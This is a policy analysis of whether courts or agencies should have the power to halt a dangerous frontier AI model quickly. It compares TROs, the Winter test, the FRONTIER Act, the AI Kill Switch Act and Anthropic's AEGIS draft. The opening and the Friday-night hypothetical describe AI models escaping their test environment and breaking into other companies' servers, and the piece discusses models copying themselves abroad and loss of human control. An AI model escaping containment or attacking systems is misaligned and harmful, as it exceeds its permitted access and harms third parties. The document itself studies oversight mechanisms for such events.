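# Court injunctions and agency orders as ways to stop a dangerous AI system quickly

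## The two routes, and what the law allows today

A government that wants a private company to stop something dangerous within hours has two legal options. Its lawyers can ask a judge for an injunction, a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. Or one of its agencies can issue an order itself, under a power the legislature granted in advance. In March 2019, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX across the United States by its own order, without involving a judge.

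In 2026 members of the US Congress began to argue over whether court injunctions or agency orders should apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The immediate cause was a break-in in July, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. Within days House members introduced two bills that would let a cabinet department order a shutdown. By October Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, was circulating a draft under which only a judge could order one. In a court-first route, such as Anthropic's, nothing stops until a judge orders it. In an agency-first route, the agency's order takes effect and the company must seek review afterwards.

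### Friday night, before a judge

Suppose Commerce Department officials learn at nine on a Friday night that a developer's model has escaped its test environment and is breaking into other companies' servers. The developer's engineers think they can contain it without switching it off, and paying customers are using the same model. The officials disagree and want it switched off immediately.

Warning the department of a danger can take longer than the legal steps to stop it. The two most detailed proposals both rely on outside experts who inspect a developer's models and must alert the department to an imminent danger. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the July bills, they have at most 72 hours to do so, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of its co-sponsor Lori Trahan. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes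 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), reports the same limit in Anthropic's draft. An expert who found an imminent danger on Friday night might lawfully report it on Monday night, although the FRONTIER Act also requires the report as soon as practicable.

On the court-first route, officials cannot halt an AI system themselves. They call the Justice Department, whose lawyers find the judge on emergency duty and ask for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order to stop an act until the judge can hold a hearing. Judges normally hear both sides before they order anything, but under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(b) a judge may act ex parte, which means after hearing only the side that asks, if two requirements are met. First, specific facts in a sworn statement must "clearly show" that immediate and irreparable injury will come before the other side can answer. A lawyer's summary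 is not enough, so someone who knows the facts has to swear to them that night. Second, the government's lawyer must certify in writing what efforts she made to notify the developer, or why the judge should not require notice.

The certificate would be hard to justify in this case. Ex parte orders suit cases where the defendant would hide money if warned or cannot be found. An AI developer has a general counsel who can be reached by phone, and the government needs the developer's own engineers to carry out the halt. A judge would probably ask why nobody had called the company, and the most likely result is a late-night conference call with both sides. The judge can still issue a temporary restraining order after the call, but the order is no longer ex parte.

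If the judge signs without hearing the developer, the order must state the date and hour it was issued and the reasons for acting without notice. It binds the developer once the developer has actual notice of it. It lasts at most 14 days, but the judge may extend it once, for good cause, by the same length. Any longer extension needs the developer's consent. The developer can ask the judge to dissolve the order before it expires, on two days' notice or less if the judge agrees.

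The short life of the order forces the next step, a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which is an order that lasts while the court decides the case. The judge must set that hearing for the earliest possible time, and if the government does not press on, the restraining order falls. Both sides now bring evidence. The test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to limit the Navy's use of sonar off southern California because it harmed whales and other marine mammals. The side that wants the injunction must show that:

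- it is likely to succeed in the case itself
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardship between the parties tips its way
- the order serves the public interest

The lower courts had accepted a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court held that this was too lenient. This matters more for AI than it did for sonar, because officials who fear a runaway model may put the chance of disaster at one in twenty and still think it well worth preventing, but a one-in-twenty harm is not likely. The government's lawyers could argue that exposure to the risk is itself the injury, and some judges might accept that. Congress could also write a more lenient test into a statute, but it would have to do so clearly. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held the National Labor Relations Board to the ordinary four factors because Congress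 had not clearly displaced them.

A developer that ignores either order is in contempt of court. In civil contempt, the judge pressures the company to comply, usually with a fine that grows each day, and can jail a responsible executive until it does. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. No schedule fixes the amounts, so a judge can scale the fine to the company. Since *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), a defendant who disobeys an injunction generally cannot answer a charge of criminal contempt by arguing that the judge should never have issued it, so it is safer to obey and appeal.

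### The same night at an agency

On the agency-first route, officials act without first going to a judge. They write a finding that sets out the facts and explains why those facts meet the statute's trigger. In the FRONTIER Act, the trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is roughly a present or impending danger that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A court that later reviews the agency's decision generally considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so a thin, hurried finding can lead the court to overturn the order.

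The order is then served, meaning formally delivered to the company. This kind of order, called a summary order, takes effect on service, before any hearing. If the company is served at 11:00, it breaks the law by running the model at 11:05. Whether the officials were right to issue the order is decided later.

The developer can ask for a stay, which suspends the order while the court reviews whether it is lawful. The usual test comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), an immigration case. The judge considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure others, and where the public interest lies. These are nearly the same as the *Winter* factors, but now the developer has to satisfy them. The developer's case is also harder to win because the judge must give the agency more deference. Under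 the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency decisions, the judge will ordinarily set aside an agency's judgment of the facts only if it was arbitrary or capricious, so a mistaken order can still be upheld.

Congress can postpone court review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order at once, which a final order later replaces. The provisional order could last up to 45 days, and during that time no court could suspend it except on constitutional claims.

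The FRONTIER Act punishes disobedience with fines of up to $10 million for each day of violation and, if the violation is willful, up to ten years in prison. But the department has no police of its own, so if a company refuses to comply, the government has to go to court on this route too. It has much less to prove there, because under the bill the judge must order compliance once the government shows a violation, whether or not it can show irreparable harm.

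Both kinds of order apply to the developer and those who knowingly act in concert with it, not to the model itself. If strangers who have heard nothing of the case are running copies of the model on their own machines, neither a restraining order nor a summary order can stop those copies until somebody identifies the strangers and names them. Nor can an order stop a model that the developer's engineers have no working way to switch off. The other July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would therefore require companies to keep a way to do so, as the office of Rep. Ted Lieu explained in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

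| | Court-first route: temporary restraining order | Agency-first route: summary order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal district judge | The head of the agency |
| On what showing | Sworn, specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury; at the later hearing, the four *Winter* factors | A written finding that the facts meet the statute's trigger; under the FRONTIER Act a preliminary determination is enough for the first order |
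| For how long | 14 days, with one extension of up to 14 more; then a preliminary injunction until the case ends | Whatever the statute sets; under the FRONTIER Act up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Who must go to court next | The government, to win a preliminary injunction | The developer, to win a stay |
| What disobedience costs | Contempt: fines that the judge sets, and possibly jail | Fixed penalties: up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act, up to $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act |

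### Why it matters who has to sue

Congress could change most of the table. It could give judges a less demanding test than *Winter*, make an agency's order expire in 14 days, or set the same fine for defying a court or agency order. With enough of these changes, the two columns would look much alike, except in the fourth row. Someone has to sue on either route, and until a judge rules, the model keeps running on the court-first route and stays off on the agency-first route.

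In an invented example, a judge needs two days to rule. If the alarm is genuine, the model will do $1 billion of damage in that time. If it is false, a halt costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day. When one alarm in ten is genuine, waiting for the judge costs $100 million on average, while halting first costs $36 million. When one in fifty is genuine, waiting costs $20 million and halting first costs about $39 million, so waiting becomes the better route. The average costs are equal when one alarm in 26 is genuine.

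The calculation leaves out deaths and the harm that a sudden halt might do, for example to a hospital whose software depends on the model. It also treats the share of genuine alarms as fixed, though officials may well raise more false ones if raising them is easy. But it helps explain why people disagree. Those who think officials are usually right and judges are slow will want the agency to act first, while those who expect many false alarms, or think a judge can rule in an hour, will not.

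The duty to sue also determines which cases a judge sees. Fighting a regulator is expensive and can damage the relationship, so a developer that will soon need the department's approval for something else may comply with a doubtful order, and no court then examines it. On the court-first route, the Justice Department tends to drop weak cases before they reach a judge, because its lawyers are reluctant to present a flimsy sworn statement. It probably drops some sound cases as well.

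### The law in December 2026

No US statute yet gives an agency the power to halt a frontier model because the model is dangerous. In *United States*, a late-November review of the field, Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam lists mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems among the congressional proposals that have not become law. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

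The states have not yet given officials the power to order a dangerous model shut off, though California's governor has just proposed doing so. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and annual outside audits begin in Illinois in 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These measures help officials learn that something has gone wrong.

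The Trump administration has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. One of them, a framework for new models, was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless calls it a de facto licensing system. Such informal pressure may delay a release, but a developer that refused to cooperate would not violate any statute.

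A judge could not simply step in either, because Rule 65 governs how a court issues an emergency order but creates no right to one. Whoever asks for the order must have a legal claim, meaning that the developer is breaking a law or is about to break one. In the Friday example, the nearest candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, which lets victims sue for an injunction. The companies whose servers the model had entered could sue under it, but the statute is aimed at people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and the developer would reply that it intended no break-in. As for the government, the Supreme Court once upheld an injunction that federal lawyers had won against the railway strikers of 1894, based on the nation's general authority over interstate commerce and the mails, but few judges would be comfortable relying on that precedent to shut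 down software.

So an official who learned of a runaway model this month could only ask the company to stop it or use whatever general statute the department's lawyers could interpret broadly enough to apply. The Commerce Department relied on such an interpretation in June 2026, when its export controls on two Anthropic models led the company to suspend them for all users until the department relented later that month.

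### The proposals

Of the live proposals, only Anthropic's clearly requires a judge's approval before a model is halted. Under its AEGIS draft, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Anthropic has a stake in the bill because the law would bind it and the June controls applied to its models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that Politico published the draft in October, while Anthropic was circulating it to lawmakers. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline includes government authority to block models deemed unsafe.

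The newest federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which is so far only an outline. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released it on 19 November. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties, and would leave states free to go further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office promises due process and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. The release does not specify which official would hold that authority or when a judge would become involved, so it is unclear whether the bill would follow the court route or the agency route. The sponsors are still taking advice on the text.

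In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill since at least September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and one other unnamed person. Under the bill as reported, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This is an agency-first design, though a narrow one if it covers only releases. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so a power over releases alone would not have covered that model. The FRONTIER Act also covers development and a company's internal use.

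California's plan would let the state order an immediate shutdown of an AI model in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom published the plan on 18 November as a set of recommendations that outside experts had helped to prepare under his September executive order. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), it also calls for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing through training and deployment, a state power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors, and verified protocols for companies to shut down their models. A federal law might override some of this. The July text of the FRONTIER Act bars new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On a plain reading, a shutdown order falls into none of those categories, though a developer would surely argue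 otherwise.

| Proposal | Who halts | The court's role | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS draft (Anthropic) | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Decides before anything stops | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | The Secretary of Commerce | Reviews final orders; filing suit does not suspend them | Introduced 23 July; Trahan summarized an updated version on 19 November, full text to follow |
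| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | None before the order | Introduced 23 July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Not named in the sponsors' release | Not specified beyond "due process" | Outline of 19 November; text to come |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | The federal government, by blocking a release | Hears the company's challenge afterwards | Under negotiation; no text as of 14 September |
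| California recommendations | The state | None described before the order | Published 18 November; not yet law |

Trahan may proceed with the November version of the FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report for this. The changes reportedly concern state laws, incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Until the new text appears, the July bill is the only full statement of how the Act's emergency power would work.

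All of the federal bills will lapse if they do not become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before then. He has more influence than he did in July, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). From January his party will control both chambers under a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules and thinks Republican interest could create openings, but it does not predict what will pass or when.

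## The case for requiring a judge's order first

Anthropic is the best-known advocate of requiring a judge's approval before any halt, and it has an obvious interest in the rule. But some people who oppose the company on regulation make parts of the same argument. They worry that an official could switch off a company's most valuable product by signing a letter.

### What a judge adds

If the Commerce secretary can halt a model on his own signature, he may be able to pressure its developer without ever signing an order. He can call the chief executive, tell her that the department has concerns about her newest model, and mention that the White House did not like her last speech. A company that would lose tens of millions of dollars a day with its model off will probably do what he wants, and no court will review the call, because he has put nothing in writing. If he must first persuade a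 judge, the threat is much weaker, because he cannot carry it out without evidence of a danger.

The directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026 gave people outside the company a concrete example of this worry. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the government's justifications questionable and complained that the people who shape AI policy face "few effective constraints". Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two free-market analysts, wrote that even those who disagree with Anthropic about regulation should not celebrate the directive. They argued that Washington should not hang a "Sword of Damocles over every lab's head", in a passage that appears in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who wants a stronger law than the one Anthropic drafted,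 conceded that an emergency shutdown power is among the easiest provisions for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted Bullock's comment in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

A federal judge is much harder to pressure than the Commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at any time. She has life tenure, so a president who dislikes her ruling cannot remove her, and her court generally assigns cases at random. The Commerce Department also exists partly to promote American business, so it may be promoting the competitors of the company it halts.

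Going to court also makes the government test its evidence before the halt. In an emergency, agency staff may base their finding on second-hand reports. But whoever signs the sworn statement for a restraining order risks prosecution for lying, and looking for someone willing to sign may reveal which facts nobody has checked. If the judge reaches the developer by phone, its engineers may be able to clear up a mistake in minutes, for example by explaining that the suspicious traffic came from a security test a customer had ordered. This protection is weaker when the judge hears only from the government, because judges have been misled in such cases.

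A mistaken halt is also hard to repair. A private party that wins a preliminary injunction must normally post security, which is money set aside to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Rule 65(c) exempts the federal government from this requirement, and a developer generally could not recover lost revenue from an agency either. If a court ruled two months later that the halt was unlawful, the developer could offer the model again, but the ruling would not bring back customers who had left.

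Defenders of the court route can point to some very fast rulings, including one from the federal district court in Washington, the court that Anthropic's draft would use. Early on Saturday 15 March 2025, lawyers for five Venezuelan men sued there to stop the government from deporting them under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798. Judge James Boasberg barred the men's removal that morning, held a hearing at five in the afternoon, and extended the order to everyone in their position before eight. But two deportation flights took off during the hearing and did not turn back. Three weeks later the Supreme Court threw the order out because the men should have sued in the district where the government was holding them. The case shows that a judge can act within a day, even on a weekend, but even a few hours can be too long. Boasberg was also ruling mainly on questions of law, whereas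 a judge asked to halt an AI model would have to decide whether a technical claim was true.

Disobeying a judge's order is contempt, but when a company defies an agency's order, the agency has to go to court to enforce it. The agency's power to order a halt therefore saves time only when a company objects but obeys without waiting for a judge. Most large companies would probably do this, so the time saved is real. But a developer that defies the order, which is the more alarming case, ends up in front of a judge either way.

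### Where Congress has already required a judge

Congress chose the court-first route for dangerous workplaces in 1970. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an inspector cannot close a site, even if she finds a danger that could kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement can remove it. Instead, she warns the employer and the workers and recommends that the Labor secretary ask a federal court for an order. The court can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the employer, but the order lasts at most five days, compared with 14 under the general rule. If the secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker at risk can sue to make him go. The Senate's version of the bill would have let the Labor Department close a plant itself, but the negotiators who merged it with the House version removed that power.

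Congress made a similar choice for chemicals in 1976. Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency sue to seize an "imminently hazardous" chemical, or to make the manufacturer warn buyers and recall it. The Act also lets the agency put a proposed rule into effect immediately in an emergency, but if the rule would ban a chemical outright, a court must first have granted relief under section 7.

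These laws show that lawmakers have trusted judges to handle lethal hazards for half a century. They are weaker evidence of how a judge would perform in a fast-moving crisis, because most employers remove a danger once an inspector points it out, and the Environmental Protection Agency has rarely used section 7.

### Anthropic's argument in June 2026

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy and can kill many people if badly designed. He proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block a model that presents unacceptable risks. He wanted that power to cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the law to include "protective measures against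 political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He took seriously the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs.

Amodei's proposal did not specify that a judge must act first, and his main analogy favors agency orders. He wanted regulators modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded the 737 MAX by its own order. Someone could accept his whole essay and still prefer an agency order, provided that something else kept politics out of the decision.

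Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), released alongside the essay, would have an agency look for specific violations, such as failing to publish a required report or hiring an evaluator with a conflict of interest. The agency could also act if the developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite existing safeguards. The remedies would range from fines to limits on models already in use.

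The framework then offers lawmakers several safeguards against abuse, which they can "mix and match":

- **Court enforcement.** The agency could obtain a remedy only by suing for it. If a catastrophe were imminent, the law could allow a provisional remedy that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it, or could put the lawsuit on a fast track.
- **Cabined discretion.** The agency could act only on the listed violations and never on its own assessment of the risk.
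- **Equal treatment.** The agency would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions through expedited court review.

So in June a judge's prior approval was one option among several, and even that option let the government act first in an emergency. Limiting officials' discretion would also do a good deal to prevent favoritism without a judge. An official with a grudge could not halt a model unless an evaluator had already found a fault. But an official who was right about a danger could not act either if the evaluator had missed it.

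### The AEGIS draft, step by step

By the autumn Anthropic had turned this menu into one requirement. The AEGIS draft is dated 29 September 2026, and Politico published it on 16 October. Applied to the runaway model on a Friday night, it would work roughly like this:

1. An outside evaluator finishes an assessment and concludes that the model poses an imminent risk. The 72-hour limit for telling the Commerce Department starts at that point, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which carries a Reuters report. The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
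2. The Commerce secretary approves a request for a halt in writing. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reads the draft as requiring a detailed explanation of why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe.
3. Government lawyers take the request to the federal district court in Washington. They have to make their own case that the model is dangerous and cannot simply rely on the evaluator's report, as Hashim points out.
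4. They must show a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control.
5. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and must consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public.
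6. If the judge agrees, she can suspend the model's release, its use, or the developer's internal use of it. The draft rules out destroying the model, so the halt is reversible.

No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model. The draft would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk.

The 72 hours are a maximum, and Commerce could learn of the danger sooner in some other way, such as a call from the companies under attack.

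### What the critics object to

Critics responded within hours of publication. Several of their objections would apply equally to a law that let the Commerce secretary act alone.

The complaints about thresholds are the clearest example. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud committed with AI would not count. Mowshowitz thinks the July attack on Hugging Face shows that the numbers are too high, because nobody died and the damage did not approach $1 billion. This doesn't quite follow, since the draft's test concerns the risk a model poses, not the harm it has already done. Still, government lawyers would have struggled to prove in July that deaths or losses on that scale were imminent. But the FRONTIER Act uses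 the same two figures for its emergency power, so a secretary acting under it would face nearly the same problem. Congress could lower the numbers on either route.

Hashim and Calvin also criticize the conditions that the draft imposes on the judge. In an ordinary lawsuit a judge would not defer to the government's account of the facts either, so the draft's phrase "without deference" mostly treats the department like any other plaintiff. The list of harms is more one-sided. Calvin notes that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm a halt would do, but not the harm the public would suffer without one. A judge would surely consider this anyway, because the government must first prove an imminent catastrophe. But if she were unsure, the instruction to consider the harm of a halt could tip her toward leaving the model on. Congress could delete that instruction and still require a court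 order.

Calvin's most serious charge is that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. State courts have a general power to order a defendant to stop endangering the public, and the draft appears to remove that power where the order would suspend a model. Calvin is objecting here to a provision that would take power away from judges, not to their involvement. States are already trying to use this power. Mowshowitz mentions in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an injunction against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

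Whether Calvin is right depends largely on how courts treat claims like these. If courts accept them, the draft would replace a useful power in many courts with a narrow one in a single court. If courts reject them, the country would lose little and gain its first explicit federal power to halt a dangerous model.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored that state's frontier AI law, argues that by Anthropic's own standard, its draft should not override any state law. The company's June framework opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and Bores considers the draft weaker than that. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a web page that summarizes the framework, called for a power to block models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". By October the FRONTIER Act contained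 a stronger blocking power than Anthropic's draft did.

Mowshowitz opposes requiring a judge's approval before a halt. He thinks a dangerous model has to be a "take it down first and we argue about it later" situation, because an AI disaster could include a permanent loss of human control. In his view, courts can weigh harms against benefits for a factory or a chemical because the danger is ordinary, but a mistake with an advanced model might leave nobody able to correct it. He takes the potential for abuse seriously, especially through threats, but would address it by letting the company go to court quickly after the halt.

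Bullock adds that the government would probably learn what happens inside a lab only through an evaluator the lab had chosen. This is a problem for the court route because a judge who insists on sworn facts needs a witness who knows them. The draft has no licensing system for evaluators, and Bullock expects them to compete for business by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Lax evaluators would hurt an agency too, but an agency can act on a strong suspicion, while a judge applying the draft's test could not.

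On timing, Mowshowitz's position is closer to the court route than it first appears. He notes that the workplace-safety law lets the Labor secretary get a restraining order without notice, and he calls this the same "take it down" plan with a fig leaf. If a judge could issue that kind of order for an AI model within an hour or two, on a low standard of proof, he and supporters of the court route would disagree only about that delay and about what happens when the judge refuses.

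Several critics attributed the draft to Anthropic's self-interest. The company has reasons to prefer judges to officials. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco paused the Trump administration's ban on government use of its technology (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026), and in June an official's directive took its best models off the market. By October it was also preparing to go public, and investors would not like a law that let one official stop its main source of revenue. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. He may be right about the motive, but that does not make a vindictive official any less dangerous.

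### Anthropic's reply and what survived

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied a few days after the leak, and Mowshowitz reprinted his reply at length. Cimino said the draft was a version of the June ideas for a small number of congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. He conceded most on state law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company admitted that its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino wanted the new text to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model.

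He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California law. He conceded much less on requiring a judge's order. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can for urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". That suggests Anthropic might accept a test that is easier for the government to meet, but he did not offer to let Commerce act without a court.

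The workplace comparison supports requiring a judge's order better than it supports the rest of the draft. Section 13 covers a danger that could kill a single worker, so a law closely modeled on it would have a far lower threshold than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Cimino also noted that the new power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security authorities. If so, officials who wanted to avoid a judge could again try the method that the government used against Anthropic in June. Unless Congress also limited those older powers, the draft would give a company less protection from a hostile administration than the draft's supporters and critics have assumed.

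The court requirement seems to have survived the criticism, though the evidence is thin. Baker Botts still described it as part of the draft on 5 November, and no revised text had become public by early December. Anthropic had made the same request of California in a letter to Governor Newsom, arguing that when a review finds a serious risk, "the government should be able to ask a court to block it", as CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported. The company also opposed a requirement to build switches that shut down a whole model, and preferred narrower steps such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer. The letter is dated 15 October, the day before the leak, so it gives only Anthropic's position before the backlash.

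Amodei's outline of 30 November moved further on the other disputed points. He now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal. He would also let the government block a model's training or deployment when its capabilities pass certain limits and its safety measures have not kept up. The government would not have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. This trigger could suit a court better than the October draft, because a judge can compare test results with a fixed limit more easily than she can predict a disaster. It is unclear from press accounts whether Amodei would still require a judge's order first.

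## The case for letting an agency order the halt itself

In the earlier Friday-night example, officials who needed a judge's approval would spend their first hours persuading lawyers, a witness and a judge while the model kept breaking into servers. Supporters of agency orders want to let the officials who already monitor the developer stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards.

### Why act before a judge does

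Those officials may know far more than a judge could learn in an evening. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive developers' incident reports and license the outside experts who inspect the largest developers' models. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if no harm resulted. When a model escaped, the under secretary's staff might already have read about earlier escapes and know which engineer to call.

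Officials could also act on a smaller chance of disaster than a court could. The bill requires only that the risk of a catastrophe be "foreseeable and material". A one-in-twenty chance would probably fail the *Winter* test, but a secretary could reasonably call it material, and a court that later reviewed his judgment would probably let it stand.

A mistaken halt is also easier to reverse than a mistaken failure to halt. The secretary can withdraw an order against a safe model the next morning, but a dangerous model left running may copy itself to computers abroad or help someone make a pathogen, and no later order can undo that. A mistaken halt does some lasting damage too, but it makes sense to accept a good many of them to avoid a mistake that is far worse and irreversible.

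Congress has accepted this reasoning for some workplaces. In November 1968 an explosion at a coal mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. The coal mine safety law that followed in 1969 let federal inspectors who found an imminent danger immediately order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, without going to a judge. Mine inspectors still have that power. A year later, Congress refused to give it to inspectors of ordinary workplaces. A plausible reason is that mine inspectors visit a limited number of similar sites several times a year, while workplace inspectors cover millions of businesses, most of which they have never visited. AI looks more like mining in this respect, because there are only a few frontier developers and the outside experts would inspect the largest of them continually.

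The sponsors of the two July bills based their case mainly on the break-in at Hugging Face. Ted Lieu wanted the federal government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Lori Trahan's office supported the FRONTIER Act by saying that an incident like this one "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

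Trahan gave a more pointed reason in September, when she called the existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Officials had shown in June that they would improvise when they wanted a model offline. A statute that required them to write down their reasons, set an end date and grant a hearing could give developers more protection than they have now, especially since section 8 would be the only basis on which any federal official could halt a model over an imminent catastrophe. Her argument supports a clear power, but Congress could give that power to judges. Whether an agency should hold it still depends on how much it matters to save the hours a court would take.

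### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House creates two kinds of emergency order. A provisional order comes first and needs only a "preliminary determination" by the Commerce secretary that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He can sign it before making the full written finding and before his staff have prepared a technical assessment. He must consult the under secretary but does not need her agreement.

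Under section 8, the official must normally notify the developer, give it a chance to fix the problem and hear its response before issuing an order. He may skip these steps if he determines that the danger is too close, but he must explain why in writing and serve the explanation with the order. Promptly afterwards, he must offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. The government's lawyer has to give a similar explanation to get a restraining order without notice, but there a judge decides whether the explanation is good enough, while under section 8 the official decides this himself.

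The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must include a timeline for compliance, so the secretary could allow a few hours for an orderly shutdown. It must also describe the conduct that creates the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any fix that would remove the risk. The secretary does not have to wait to see whether the developer makes the fix.

The secretary can also order less than a full shutdown. An order can cover only particular users, purposes or channels of access, or apply only while certain safeguards are missing. In the Friday example, he might stop the developer from running the model in its own security tests but let paying customers keep using it, if the evidence suggested that only the test copies were attacking anyone. This makes it easier to act early, because he can start with a narrow order that has little effect on the developer.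 A judge could tailor an injunction in the same way, but she would need to understand the developer's systems well enough to decide what to restrict.

The order would be hard to evade by changing the model. Unless the secretary provides otherwise, it covers versions that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It covers any model developed after the order that learned in substantial part from the halted model's outputs. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and helps break it.

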